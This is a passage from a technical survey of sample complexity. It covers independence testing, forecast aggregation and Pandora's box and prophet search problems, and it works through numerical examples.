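Independence is a weaker hypothesis than uniformity, since the marginals can be anything. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, found the number of samples needed to distinguish independent variables from every distribution at least ε away from all product distributions. If the i-th variable has k_i values and K is the product of all the k_i, the number is of the order of the larger of

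√K/ε² and k_max^(1/3)·K^(1/3)/ε^(4/3),

where k_max is the largest of the k_i. If all variables have the same number of values k, the first expression is always the larger, so the bound is k^(n/2)/ε². *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) had already given a test that achieves this in the equal case. The second expression matters when one variable has far more values than all the others combined. For a yes/no question and a postcode with 100,000 possible values, with ε = 0.1, the two expressions are about 45,000 and 58,000.

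The lower bound of √K/ε² follows from the same comparison as before. The uniform distribution is a product distribution, while almost every pattern of hidden signs gives a distribution far from all product distributions. A reliable independence test would therefore also distinguish the uniform distribution from those with hidden signs.

For two variables, the test of Diakonikolas and Kane combines one respondent's first answer with another's second answer. This produces a sample from the product of the marginals, whether or not the variables are independent. The analyst can then compare these artificial respondents with real ones. For many variables, *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Azizi and Stevens, 2026) splits them into two or three groups with at most √K joint outcomes each. In the survey, two groups of ten questions have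 1,024 possible sets of answers each. The analyst tests whether the two groups are independent, then learns the joint distribution within each group. Learning these distributions takes only on the order of 1,024/ε² respondents, and the estimates show any dependence within a group.

Extra information does not remove the √K term. Aliakbarpour and colleagues give the analyst a prediction of the full joint distribution, which may be inaccurate. An accurate prediction reduces the second expression in the bound, but √K/ε² remains, so the number of samples needed for 20 yes/no questions stays at the same order of magnitude. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) finds that testing independence still takes about √K samples, up to logarithmic factors, when the analyst receives a message from an untrusted prover.

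For the survey with ε = 0.1, the three main costs compare as follows. The last column takes constants into account and allows a failure probability of about 5 percent, using fair coins for the two learning tasks and the paired distributions for the test:

| Task | Formula | Respondents by formula | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, assuming independence | n/ε² | 2,000 | 500 |
| Testing uniformity | √K/ε² | 102,400 | 120,000 |
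| Learning with no assumption | K/ε² | 105 million | 17 million |

Testing independence takes about √K/ε² respondents, the same formula as for testing uniformity, while learning the distribution when independence is assumed takes about n/ε². The ratio between the two grows exponentially with the number of questions. With 40 yes/no questions and ε = 0.1, testing the assumption takes about 105 million respondents, compared with 4,000 for learning the distribution under it.

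### Testing independence within a network

The test becomes much cheaper if the analyst already knows that the population follows a Bayesian network with small d. Bhattacharyya, Canonne and Yang (2023), in *Independence Testing for Bounded Degree Bayesian Network*, object that the hard distributions in the general lower bound take exponentially many bits to describe. For networks with at most d parents per variable and unknown links, they give a test that needs about

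2^(d/2)·n/ε²

samples, up to a factor of d²·log n. They also prove that on the order of 2^(d/2)·n/ε² samples are necessary when d is at most a small multiple of log n. With d = 3, the formula gives about 5,700 respondents for the survey, compared with 16,000 for learning the network and 102,400 for a test without the assumption.

In such a network, unlike under the parity rule, dependence can always be detected in a small group of variables. If the joint distribution is at Hellinger distance ε or more from the product of its marginals, then some group of d + 1 variables, consisting of one variable and its parents, has a joint distribution at distance at least ε/√n from the product of its own marginals. The analyst can test each group of d + 1 questions separately, using the same respondents for every group. For d = 3 there are 4,845 groups of four questions, each with only 16 possible sets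 of answers. The bound includes a factor of n because each group must be tested at distance ε/√n instead of ε.

The lower bound extends a construction by Canonne, Kane and colleagues for d = 1. They divide the variables into pairs at random and give each pair a slight correlation, positive or negative, of order ε/√n. In the 20-question survey, an analyst who knew the pairs would have to examine only ten correlations, but without knowing them has to examine all 190, and chance produces many correlations of that size among unrelated questions. Distinguishing these populations from fair coins therefore takes on the order of n/ε² samples, which is, up to logarithmic factors, as many as learning the tree takes. Bhattacharyya, Canonne and Yang add d − 1 variables that act as a pointer. Each value of the pointer has its own pattern of positive and negative correlations, but the pairs stay the same.

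The limit on d is an assumption, and testing whether it holds takes exponentially many samples. Bhattacharyya, Canonne and Yang prove that when d is small compared with n, testing whether an arbitrary distribution is a network with at most d parents per variable takes on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² samples, or √K/ε². Their theorem extends to any class that includes the uniform distribution and can be learned from few enough samples.

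The proof compares the number of possible outputs of a learning method with the number of patterns of hidden signs. A method that sees m questionnaires receives 20m bits, so it has at most 2^(20m) possible outputs, and every distribution in the class must be close to one of them. For product distributions with m = 2,000, that is 2^40,000 outputs. There are 2^524,288 patterns of hidden signs, so nearly all of the patterns are far from every distribution in the class. But no test can distinguish a random pattern from the uniform distribution, which belongs to the class, with fewer than about √K/ε² samples. Containing relatively few distributions therefore makes a class easy to learn, but it also means that testing for membership takes many samples.

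### Relying on an assumption that is too expensive to check

Suppose an analyst has 2,000 respondents and assumes that their answers to different questions are independent. If the answers are in fact independent fair coins, the error of the product estimate is about 0.04. If instead a random half of all possible sets of answers never occurs and the other half are equally common, each question still looks like a fair coin and almost every small group of questions still looks independent, but the error is about 1/2. The expected number of pairs of respondents with identical answers rises only from 1.9 to 3.8, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two cases reliably. The 0.04 figure therefore depends on an assumption that the sample can hardly test.

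The sample can still rule out simpler kinds of dependence. About 2,500 respondents are enough to estimate, for every group of up to four questions, the probability that all answers in the group are yes. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all of these estimates are within 0.05 of the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence. A large difference between an estimate and the product of the marginals would show that the answers are not independent. If there are no large differences, the answers could still have weak dependence spread over many questions or dependence that involves five or more.

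Confidence in the assumption must then come mainly from knowing how the data arise. Separately tossed coins are independent because nothing connects them, and we can know this without sampling their joint outcomes. Bhattacharyya, Canonne and Yang mention gene expression as an application of sparse networks, because most genetic networks are known to have few links. Such knowledge can be wrong, but it can justify an assumption that a sample of realistic size could not confirm.

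The effect of wrongly assuming independence also depends on the decision. The expected number of yeses depends only on the marginals, so the product estimate gives it correctly under any dependence. In the parity example, every utility that depends on at most 19 of the 20 answers has the same expectation as under independence.

An analyst can also check the chosen strategy instead of the assumption. After using the product estimate to pick a strategy with utilities between 0 and 1, they can measure its average utility on new respondents. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 respondents are enough to estimate its true value to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the dependence among the answers. In the parity example, the product estimate values a bet that pays 1 if the number of yeses is odd at 0.5, but the bet would pay nothing for any of the new respondents. This check covers only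 the strategy the analyst picked. If they had rejected the opposite bet at a price of 0.6 because the product estimate valued it at 0.5, measuring the chosen alternative would not reveal that the rejected bet always pays 1.

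## Combining the forecasts of several experts

A weather website gives a 40 percent chance of rain tomorrow, a phone app gives 85 percent, and a friend who knows meteorology says 65 percent. In *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, Lin and Chen (2023) ask how many past cases it takes to learn the best way to combine such forecasts. In their model, each of n experts sees one of k private signals and honestly reports the probability of a yes/no event given that signal. An analyst has m past cases, each with the n reports and the outcome. Each expert knows how their own signal relates to the event, but nobody knows the joint distribution of all the signals and the event.

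Ten experts with four signals each have 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint signals, as many as the sets of answers in the 20-question survey.

### The best combination of the reports

A combination rule f turns the n reports into a single probability. Its loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The best rule, f*, gives the probability of the event conditional on all the reports. If this probability is f* and the analyst forecasts f instead, the expected loss is

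f*(1 − f*) + (f − f*)².

The first term is the same for every rule, so the extra loss from using f is the average of (f − f*)². The analyst wants to reduce this average to ε. Since ε is a squared error, ε = 0.01 means the forecasts are typically off by 0.1.

Even the best way of combining experts' forecasts can do much worse than a forecast made directly from their signals. In an exclusive-or example that Lin and Chen take from earlier work, two experts each see a separate fair coin toss, and the event occurs if the coins differ. One coin gives no information about the event, so both experts always report 0.5. The best rule for combining their reports also forecasts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25, while someone who saw both coins would have a loss of zero. More past cases would not help, because the reports never vary.

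If each coin instead lands heads 51 percent of the time, an expert who sees heads reports 0.49 and one who sees tails reports 0.51. Each report then reveals how that expert's coin landed, and the event occurs exactly when the reports differ. An analyst can learn this from a handful of past cases and then forecast perfectly, even though both reports are always close to 0.5.

### Signals that can be related in any way

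For two or more experts and arbitrary joint distributions, Lin and Chen prove that the number of past cases needed is at least of order (k^(n−2) + log(1/δ))/ε and at most of order (k^n + log(1/δ))/ε².

The upper bound follows from the k^n/ε² theorem for arbitrary distributions. A case consists of the reports and the outcome, so it has at most 2k^n possible values. Learning the distribution of cases to within ε in total variation is enough to choose a rule whose loss is within 2ε of the lowest possible. The chosen rule is a lookup table that gives, for each combination of reports, the event's frequency among past cases with those reports.

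A direct calculation of the table's error gives a better bound. As in a Bayesian network, the estimates for rare combinations are less accurate but affect the average less, so each combination of reports adds at most about 1/(4m) to the average squared error. If the table gives 1/2 for combinations it has not seen, the bound at most doubles. The average error over all k^n combinations is therefore at most k^n/(2m), so k^n/(2ε) past cases are enough to bring it down to ε.

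Lin and Chen left open whether the number of cases grows like 1/ε or 1/ε². They conjecture 1/ε and prove it for distributions in which no joint outcome is much rarer than the average one. The calculation for the lookup table doesn't need that condition, but the calculation bounds only the average error. A high-probability guarantee seems to follow from *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression* (Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy, 2021), which constructs an estimator for linear regression with d coefficients. The estimator's extra squared error is of order d/m, however the predictors are distributed. The lookup table is a linear regression with one yes/no predictor for each combination of reports, so d is k^n.

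#### From a combination rule to a distribution

For the lower bound, Lin and Chen show that a good combination rule reveals an unknown distribution D over the K = k^n joint signals. In their construction the event has probability 1/2. If it fails, all joint signals are equally likely, and if it occurs, the joint signal follows D. As long as the reports identify the signals, Bayes' rule gives, for each joint signal s,

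f* = D(s)/(1/K + D(s)), and therefore D(s) = (1/K)·f*/(1 − f*).

For example, if the best forecast is 2/3, D gives that joint signal twice the uniform probability.

If an approximately optimal rule has squared error ε, its average absolute error is at most √ε. Inserting its forecasts into the formula then gives an estimate of D with a total variation error of order √ε, provided no joint signal has a probability many times larger than 1/K.

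Someone can therefore learn D from samples by using a forecasting method. They toss a fair coin to create each artificial case. On heads, the event occurs and the joint signal is the next sample from D. On tails, the event does not occur and they draw the joint signal uniformly at random. They work out what each expert would report, apply the forecasting method to these cases, and convert the resulting rule into an estimate of D. So the forecasting method needs at least as many cases as it takes to learn D to within order √ε. For a family of distributions with h hidden signs, that is on the order of h/(√ε)², or h/ε.

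#### Probabilities revealed by the reports

The difficulty is in working out the reports. When an expert sees signal s_i, the report is

r_i = D(s_i)/(1/k + D(s_i)),

where D(s_i) is the signal's marginal probability under D. Someone who doesn't know D may not be able to calculate this. Real reports also contain information that samples from D lack. With four signals, a single report of 0.528 shows that the expert's signal has probability 0.28 when the event occurs, which an analyst could otherwise estimate only from many samples. If D were a product distribution, seeing each expert's four reports once would be enough to determine it.

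Sometimes such information makes past outcomes unnecessary. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely states. One expert reports 0.3 in states 1 and 2 and 0.7 in state 3, while another reports 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in states 2 and 3. Both are calibrated, so the event's probability is 0.1 in state 1 and averages 0.3 over states 1 and 2. It must therefore be 0.5 in state 2.

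Each possible report of each expert gives one equation of this kind. With three states, there can be enough equations, but ten experts with four signals each give at most 40 equations for 1,048,576 unknown probabilities.

Lin and Chen give every distribution in their family the same marginals, so the reports reveal nothing about D. An expert's report for a given signal is then the same number under every D, and anyone who knows the family can calculate it. An expert's signals must still have different marginal probabilities so that the reports identify the signals, as with the biased coins.

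The construction groups joint signals into blocks that agree on the first n − 2 experts' signals. It splits the possible signals of each of the last two experts into a lower and an upper half. Each block has a hidden sign. If the sign is plus, D gives slightly more probability to joint signals in which the last two experts' signals are in the same half, and slightly less to the others. A minus sign reverses these shifts. The increases and decreases cancel for every signal of every expert, so the marginals stay fixed. There are k^(n−2) blocks, each with one sign to learn, which gives the lower bound of k^(n−2)/ε.

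The proof also works with smaller blocks. If k is even, one can divide the signals of each of the last two experts into pairs, so that each block contains only four joint signals. The shifts still cancel, and there are now k^n/4 hidden signs. The rest of the proof then gives a lower bound of order k^n/ε, which matches the upper bound for the lookup table.

#### Ten experts with four signals each

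For ten experts with four signals each and ε = 0.01, k^(n−2)/ε is about 6.6 million cases and k^n/ε² is about 10 billion. The bound for the lookup table, k^n/(2ε), is 52 million.

The constants in Lin and Chen's proof are too small to give a useful minimum sample size. The proof requires ε to be below about two in a million, and for ε = 10^−6 it rules out only samples of fewer than about 2,000 cases. A more extreme example gives a more informative figure. Suppose that each expert's four signals have probabilities 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 when the event occurs and 1/4 each when it fails, so the reports are about 47, 49, 51 and 53 percent. The signals with probabilities 0.22 and 0.28 form one half, and the other two form the other half. For each of the 65,536 combinations of the first eight reports, a hidden sign determines whether, when the event occurs, the last two experts' signals are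 always in the same half or always in opposite halves.

An analyst who knows the sign can rule out the event for half of the combinations of the last two reports, and should forecast about 2/3 on average for the rest. One past case in which the event occurred with the same first eight reports reveals the sign. Without such a case, the best forecast is about 1/2, with an average squared error of about 1/12. With m past cases, the average squared error over all blocks is about (1/12)·exp(−m/131,072), so it takes about 280,000 cases to reach 0.01. This holds for every method, even though no expert reports a probability far from 50 percent.

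### Experts who are independent given the outcome

We need far fewer cases if the experts' signals are independent given the outcome, meaning that once we know whether the event occurred, one expert's signal tells us nothing more about another's. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as perhaps the simplest model for combining forecasts.

The best rule then has a closed formula, which Lin and Chen credit to Robert Bordley. Let p be the prior probability of the event and ρ = p/(1 − p) its prior odds. By Bayes' rule, an expert's reported odds are

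r_i/(1 − r_i) = ρ·L_i,

where L_i is the probability of the expert's signal when the event occurs, divided by its probability when the event fails. With conditional independence, the odds given all the signals are ρ·L₁·L₂·…·L_n. Multiplying the n reported odds would include the prior odds n times instead of once, so one divides the product by ρ^(n−1). Converting the result back into a probability gives

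f*(r) = 1/(1 + ρ^(n−1)·Π (1 − r_i)/r_i).

The prior odds are the only unknown, but they strongly affect the combined forecast. Suppose ten experts all report 40 percent. If the prior probability is also 40 percent, none of them has learned anything, and the combined forecast is 40 percent. If the prior is 20 percent, each has found separate evidence for the event, and the combined forecast is 99.98 percent. If the prior is 50 percent, each has found separate evidence against the event, and the combined forecast is 1.7 percent. The average of the reports is 40 percent in all three cases.

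#### The number of past cases

The simplest method is to estimate the prior from how often the event occurred in m past cases. An error in this estimate matters more when there are more experts, because the formula for combining n forecasts raises the prior odds to the power n − 1. If the prior is 1/2, the average squared error of the combined forecast is at most about (n − 1)²/(4m). To keep this error within ε = 0.01, about 2,000 cases are enough with ten experts and about 245,000 with a hundred.

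Lin and Chen obtain a bound that does not depend on n or k. They consider all the rules that the formula gives for different values of ρ, and choose the one with the lowest average loss on the past cases. As ρ increases, the forecast for any given set of reports falls, so the loss in each past case either only rises or only falls. It therefore crosses any threshold at most once. For two past cases with a threshold each, varying ρ produces at most three of the four possible patterns of above and below, so the pseudo-dimension is 1. The number of cases needed is then of order

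(1/ε²)·log(1/(εδ)).

Additional experts don't increase this number. With many informative experts, the combined forecast is usually close to 0 or 1, where an error in ρ has little effect. If the experts are nearly uninformative, their reports are all close to the prior and so reveal it. Lin and Chen prove that (1/ε)·log(1/δ) cases are enough in both situations, although their theorem about informative experts requires at least 679 experts when ε = 0.01.

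Their general lower bound is also (1/ε)·log(1/δ). The proof uses two populations whose priors differ by order √ε/n. In both populations, it often happens that every expert reports 0.5. The best forecast then depends on the (n − 1)th power of the prior odds, so the small difference between the priors becomes a difference of order √ε between the forecasts.

The gap between 1/ε and 1/ε² may be mostly due to the method of proof, since the general pseudo-dimension theorem does not use the fact that the best rule belongs to the set. *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (2013) studies squared error in problems where the best rule does belong to the set. For sets of dimension d, the best worst-case error is at most of order (d/m)·log(m/d), which suggests that the one-parameter formula needs about (1/ε)·log(1/ε) cases.

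For ten experts with four signals each, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give these figures, without constant factors:

| Relationship between the signals | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 6.6 million | 10 billion |
| Independent given the outcome | 300 | 76,000 |

Lin and Chen also mention an intermediate model in which the experts share some of their evidence. Results by Babichenko and Garber imply that it can be learned from on the order of n²/ε² cases, or a million here, but no lower bound is known.

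#### Rules that use no past cases

When the joint distribution is unknown, the predominant approach, according to Tang and Zhang, is to choose a rule for the worst case instead of learning one from data. Such rules can perform badly even with infinitely many conditionally independent experts. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) gives an example in which every expert reports either 25 or 75 percent. The event's prior probability is 50 percent in one population and 70 percent in another. If a quarter of the experts report 25 percent and the rest report 75 percent, the event occurs in the first population but not in the second. Every rule that uses only the reports therefore has an extra loss of at least 3/32 in one of the populations.

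One past case with its outcome would be enough to tell these two populations apart. Knowing how often each expert makes each report would also be enough, because a calibrated expert's average report equals the prior. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) notes that combining conditionally independent forecasts of a yes/no event becomes trivial with this knowledge.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

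In practice, the simple average of the forecasts often does better than combinations fitted to past data. *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021) cites Robert Clemen's 1989 review of more than two hundred articles, which recommended the simple average as a benchmark. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle".

The exponential bound explains why analysts cannot simply replace weighted averages with the best possible rule, but it does not explain why fitted weights do worse than equal ones. A common explanation for the worse performance is that there are too few past cases. Lin and Chen list studies with 24, 69, 87 and 100 cases. With ten experts and four signals each, 100 cases cover at most 0.01 percent of the possible combinations of reports, so nobody could learn an unrestricted rule from them. But most of the methods that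 lose to the simple average fit one weight per forecaster, so the number of weights grows only linearly with n.

Ordinary estimation error can explain that when the data set is small. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate* (2025) points out that equal weights are not optimal if some forecasters have a larger error variance than others. But the gain from better weights can be small. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances 1 and 1.5. Equal weights give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.625, and the best weights, 0.6 and 0.4, reduce it to 0.6, or by 4 percent. Estimating one weight from m cases increases the expected squared error by roughly a fraction 1/m. With 24 cases, that increase is also about 4 percent, so the fitted weights gain almost nothing over equal weights.

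Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis gave an explanation of this kind in 2009. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes their explanation as saying that the simple average can do better than estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, adds that weights estimated from data are random, which can make a combination of unbiased forecasts biased. Accounting for correlations between forecasters' errors makes estimation harder still, since ten forecasters have 45 pairwise correlations. In an early study by Robert Winkler and Spyros Makridakis, adjusting the weights for each forecaster's past accuracy improved the combined forecast, but more elaborate methods often did worse than the simple average. One would expect this if estimation error is the main problem.

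More data would help less if the best weights change over time. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such changes, including sudden breaks in the process that generates the data, as another cause. Even Lin and Chen's upper bounds would then no longer apply, because they assume that past and future cases come from the same distribution.

The comparisons between fitted and equal weights may also be flawed. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual tests of forecast accuracy can hardly detect the effect of different weights, because uncertainty about the underlying forecasting models is much larger. If so, a study that finds no significant advantage for fitted weights is weak evidence that there is none. Insensitive tests would not explain why equal weights often forecast more accurately, but estimation error does.

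*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to choose the weights for combining the forecasts, using simulated time series for which the correct weights are known. This avoids the shortage of past cases, but the weights will be good only if real series resemble the simulated ones.

A fitted rule can also do worse than an average when it relies on a false assumption. If ten experts all say 40 percent because they read the same report, the correct combined forecast is 40 percent. With a prior of 20 percent, the formula for conditionally independent experts would count the same evidence ten times and give 99.98 percent. Averaging gives the correct forecast here, but it is too cautious when the experts have separate evidence.

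### Asking the experts another question

Asking experts one more question can sometimes separate their shared evidence from their private evidence. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, consider experts who estimate a sum of independent quantities, each with an average of zero. Each expert sees one private quantity and one shared by all, and reports the sum of the two. For example, if the private quantities are 2, −1 and 3 and the shared one is 4, the reports are 6, 3 and 7. The correct answer is 8, but someone who sees only the reports cannot tell how much of each is shared.

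The analyst can ask the first expert to predict the second expert's report. The first expert knows the shared quantity and expects the second's private quantity to be zero, so she predicts 4. Subtracting 4 from each report gives the private quantities, and adding them to the shared 4 gives 8. In a more general model, where any group of experts may share a quantity, Frongillo and colleagues show that n suitable questions are enough to recover the best estimate.

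The experts can answer such questions because they know the joint distribution, which nobody knows in Lin and Chen's model. Predicting another expert's report would not help with the two fair coins, since each expert knows that the other will report 0.5.

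## Searching among options of uncertain value

The analyst who combines forecasts receives every report for free. In other decisions, people must pay for each piece of information, or they lose any option they don't take immediately.

In *Pandora's problem*, which the economist Martin Weitzman formulated in 1979, a searcher faces n closed boxes. Each contains a reward drawn from a known distribution, and opening a box has a fixed cost. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, may stop at any point, and keeps the best reward found. The payoff is that reward minus the total opening cost.

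Weitzman solved the problem for independent rewards. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) states his rule using a *reservation value* τ for each box, at which the expected excess of the reward over τ equals the opening cost. The searcher opens boxes in decreasing order of reservation value and stops once the best reward found is at least as large as the next reservation value. Suppose two boxes cost 0.1 each to open. Box A contains 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and box B always contains 0.6. The reservation value of A solves 0.3·(1 − τ) = 0.1, which gives 0.67, while that of B is 0.5. The searcher should therefore open A first, although B is worth more on average. Starting with A earns an expected 0.55 after costs, compared with 0.52 for starting with B, because finding 1 in A saves the cost of opening B.

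In the *prophet problem*, looking is free, but the rewards arrive in a fixed order and the searcher must take each one immediately or lose it. If the rewards are independent, the searcher can find the best policy by working backwards. With three rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1, the last is worth 0.5 on average, so the searcher should take the second if it is at least 0.5. This rule earns an average of 0.625 from the last two rewards, so the searcher should take the first if it is at least 0.625. The full policy earns 0.695 on average, while a prophet who foresaw all three rewards would earn 0.75. For any independent rewards, the best policy earns at least half as much as the prophet on average.

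A searcher who doesn't know the distributions has to learn a policy from m past rounds, each recording all n rewards. The aim is to come within ε of the best policy, not of the prophet.

### Strong monotonicity

Let all rewards be independent and lie between 0 and 1. One reward distribution is *stochastically larger* than another if its reward is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. A bad policy can earn less on average when a reward becomes stochastically larger. Suppose the first of two rewards is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and the second is always 1. A searcher who takes the first reward if it is at least 0.5, and otherwise takes the second, earns 0.8 on average. If the first reward is always 0.6, the same policy earns only 0.6.

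A problem is *strongly monotone* if the policy that is optimal for one distribution earns at least as much when applied to a stochastically larger one. Guo and colleagues prove that both search problems have this property. In the prophet problem, the threshold for each reward equals the value of continuing under the smaller distribution. If a larger reward crosses the threshold, the searcher gets at least that value. If it stays below, the searcher continues, and the later rewards are no worse than before. In Pandora's problem, a larger reward can make the searcher stop earlier, but only with a reward at least as large as the next box's reservation value.

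The learner applies the policy π that is optimal for the product empirical distribution. When rewards can take any value in an interval, this estimate is at total variation distance 1 from the truth, because it gives all its probability to the values observed, so the general guarantee for product distributions is useless. The analysis instead uses strong monotonicity and two other distributions, which the learner does not have to compute. In the stochastic order, one is slightly larger than the true distribution, the other is slightly smaller, and the estimate lies between them with high probability. With enough samples, both of these distributions are within ε/2 of the truth in total variation.

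The payoff of π under the true distribution is at least its payoff under the larger distribution minus ε/2. By strong monotonicity, its payoff under the larger distribution is at least its payoff under the estimate. Policy π is optimal under the estimate, and its payoff there is at least the highest payoff achievable under the smaller distribution. The payoff of the best policy under the true distribution drops by at most ε/2 when the smaller distribution replaces the true one, so π is within ε of the best.

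To build the two distributions, Guo and colleagues shift the cumulative probability F of each reward up or down by about

√(2F(1 − F)·Γ) + Γ, where Γ = ln(2mn/δ)/m.

The shift is as large as the plausible error in the observed frequencies. It changes each marginal by a squared Hellinger distance of order Γ·ln(1/Γ), however many values the reward can take. With m samples, these squared distances sum to about n/m over the n marginals, ignoring logarithmic factors, so about n/ε² samples are enough.

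### Comparison with rounding the rewards

One can also round every reward down to a multiple of ε, which leaves about k = 1/ε values, and apply the nk/ε² sample bound for product distributions. This gives n/ε³ for the prophet problem. The bound is larger for Pandora's problem because opening costs can push the payoff down to −n. Rescaling payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the permitted error to about ε/n, which raises the bound to n³/ε³.

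Guo and colleagues avoid the rescaling with an observation about sensible searchers, who open a box only if the expected improvement in their best reward covers the cost. The improvements add up to at most 1, so very high total costs are rare. The chance of paying more than a constant times log(1/ε) is at most ε, and a policy that stops at that point loses almost nothing. For n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the bounds without constants and logarithms are:

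| Argument | Prophet problem | Pandora's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the rewards | 20,000 | 8 million |
| Strong monotonicity | 2,000 | 2,000 |

For the prophet problem with δ = 0.05, the logarithms multiply 2,000 by about 44 and 20,000 by only 3, which, ignoring constants, reverses the order of the two bounds. At ε = 0.01, the strong monotonicity bound is smaller by a factor of almost four. In Pandora's problem, it is much smaller even at ε = 0.1.

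Counting policies gives an explicit sample size for the prophet problem. If each of the first 19 thresholds is a multiple of 0.05, there are 21^19 policies, and one of them is within 0.05 of the best possible. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 49,000 samples are enough to put every policy's average payoff within 0.025 of its expected payoff, with 95 percent confidence. The policy with the highest average is then within 0.1 of the best possible. The list is too long to search one policy at a time, but working backwards through the product empirical distribution is quick. This argument uses independence only to show that the list contains a nearly optimal policy. If the rewards depend on each other, the same samples still identify a policy within 0.05 of the best one on the list.

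#### Twenty boxes that barely pay

Any method for Pandora's problem needs at least about n/ε² samples. For n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the hard case has 20 boxes that cost 0.05 each to open. Each box contains a reward of 1 with probability either 0.055 or 0.045, and otherwise nothing. Opening a box gains 0.005 on average if the probability is 0.055 and loses 0.005 if it is 0.045. After 2,000 samples, the observed frequency of rewards falls on the wrong side of 0.05 for about 15 percent of the boxes. As in the lower bound for independent variables, misjudging a fixed share of the boxes reduces the expected payoff by an amount on the order of ε.

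### Boxes that reveal where to look next

When the boxes' values are independent, opening one box provides no information about the others, so Weitzman's order can be fixed in advance. But prices on competing websites, or driving times on neighbouring roads, are related, so the best box to open next can depend on everything seen so far. A *fully adaptive* policy makes full use of this information and needs an instruction for every partial history. If each box can hold k values, there are k^j possible histories after j boxes.

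*Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2020) studies the version with prices instead of rewards. The searcher pays 1 for each box opened, plus the lowest price found, and wants to minimize the total. They argue that nobody can learn a good fully adaptive policy from samples, because the first few prices might encode the location of a free item. They give this as an example, not a theorem, but a specific case is easy to work out.

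Suppose that 20 code boxes each hold a price of 10,000 or 10,001, with equal probability. Among 1,000 further boxes, one holds a price of 0 and the rest hold 10,000. The pattern of the 20 code prices determines which box is free. Someone who knows the rule can open the code boxes and then the free one, for a total of 21 (21 openings plus a price of 0). If the pattern is unfamiliar, finding the free box takes about 500 openings. After 10,000 samples, 99 percent of the 1,048,576 possible patterns are still unfamiliar. With that many samples, if the rule assigns locations at random, every learning method has a total of at least 495 on average. Getting the average below 42, twice the optimum, takes at least 2.6 million samples, and adding ten code boxes multiplies that number by more than 800.

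The prophet problem has the same difficulty. Suppose the first 20 rewards are each 0 or 0.01, the next is 0.5, and the last is 0 or 1 depending on the pattern of the first 20. If half the patterns lead to a 1, a searcher who knows the rule earns 0.75 on average, while one who doesn't know it can expect only 0.5 on a pattern they haven't seen before.

In these examples, as with the hidden signs, one pattern provides no evidence about another, so the exponential bound limits the decision as well as the estimate.

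### Policies with a fixed opening order

Chawla and colleagues therefore compare their method with a weaker standard, the best *partially adaptive* policy. Such a policy fixes the order of the boxes in advance but may use all the prices seen so far to decide when to stop. They chose this standard because the optimal policy for independent boxes has this form.

Their argument starts with an imaginary searcher who must open the boxes in a fixed order but knows all the prices in advance, and so stops at the best time. If c_i is the price in the i-th box of the order, this searcher pays the smallest value of i + c_i. For n boxes, that is between 1 and n more than the lowest price. The lowest price is the same for every order, so it cancels out when comparing orders. The rest of the payment varies by at most n − 1, however many prices are possible.

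There are only n! orders, so the fixed-list argument applies. With 20 boxes, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, a number whose natural logarithm is about 42. About 8,300 samples are enough to estimate every order's cost, relative to the lowest price, to within one box opening with 95 percent confidence. In general, the number of samples is polynomial in n.

A real searcher cannot foresee the prices, so Chawla and colleagues decide when to stop searching by using a generalization of the *ski rental problem*, in which a skier who does not know how long the season will last must decide each day whether to rent or buy. Opening another box is like renting for a day, and taking the best price so far is like buying. With a randomized stopping rule, the searcher pays on average at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times what a searcher with foresight would pay.

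#### Some loss from the stopping rule

Even with unlimited computing time, polynomially many samples are not enough to match the best partially adaptive policy exactly, because its stopping rule may also depend on a code. In a modified version of the example, all the nonzero prices are 1,000 or 1,001, and the code determines only whether there is a free box, which is equally likely either way. The free box's position is random. A searcher who knows the rule reads the code and then either searches or takes a price of 1,000, for an average cost of about 770. For a learner who has not seen the code before, searching is not worth the cost, and the best policy costs about 1,000. This is about 30 percent more, although the opening order never changes.

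### From a factor of 9.22 to a factor of 4

Trying all n! orders to find the best one on the samples takes far too long. Chawla and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds an order costing at most 5.83 times as much as the best one, if the searcher has foresight. The stopping rule adds a factor of 1.58, which raises the bound to 9.22.

Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, obtain a better factor with a simpler method, which applies Weitzman's rule and recalculates the reservation values after each box. For prices, the reservation value is the price at which the expected saving equals the opening cost, and the searcher opens the box with the lowest one. Take ten equally likely scenarios and three boxes that each cost 1 to open and contain a price of either 0 or 100. The price is 0 for box A in scenarios 1 to 6, for B in 1 to 5,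 and for C in 7 to 10. The reservation values are initially 1.67, 2 and 2.5, so the searcher opens A first. If A's price is 100, only scenarios 7 to 10 remain, where B's price is always 100 and C's is always 0. After recalculating, the searcher opens C next, for an average total cost of 1.4. A searcher who treated the boxes as independent would open B second, which would raise the average to 1.8.

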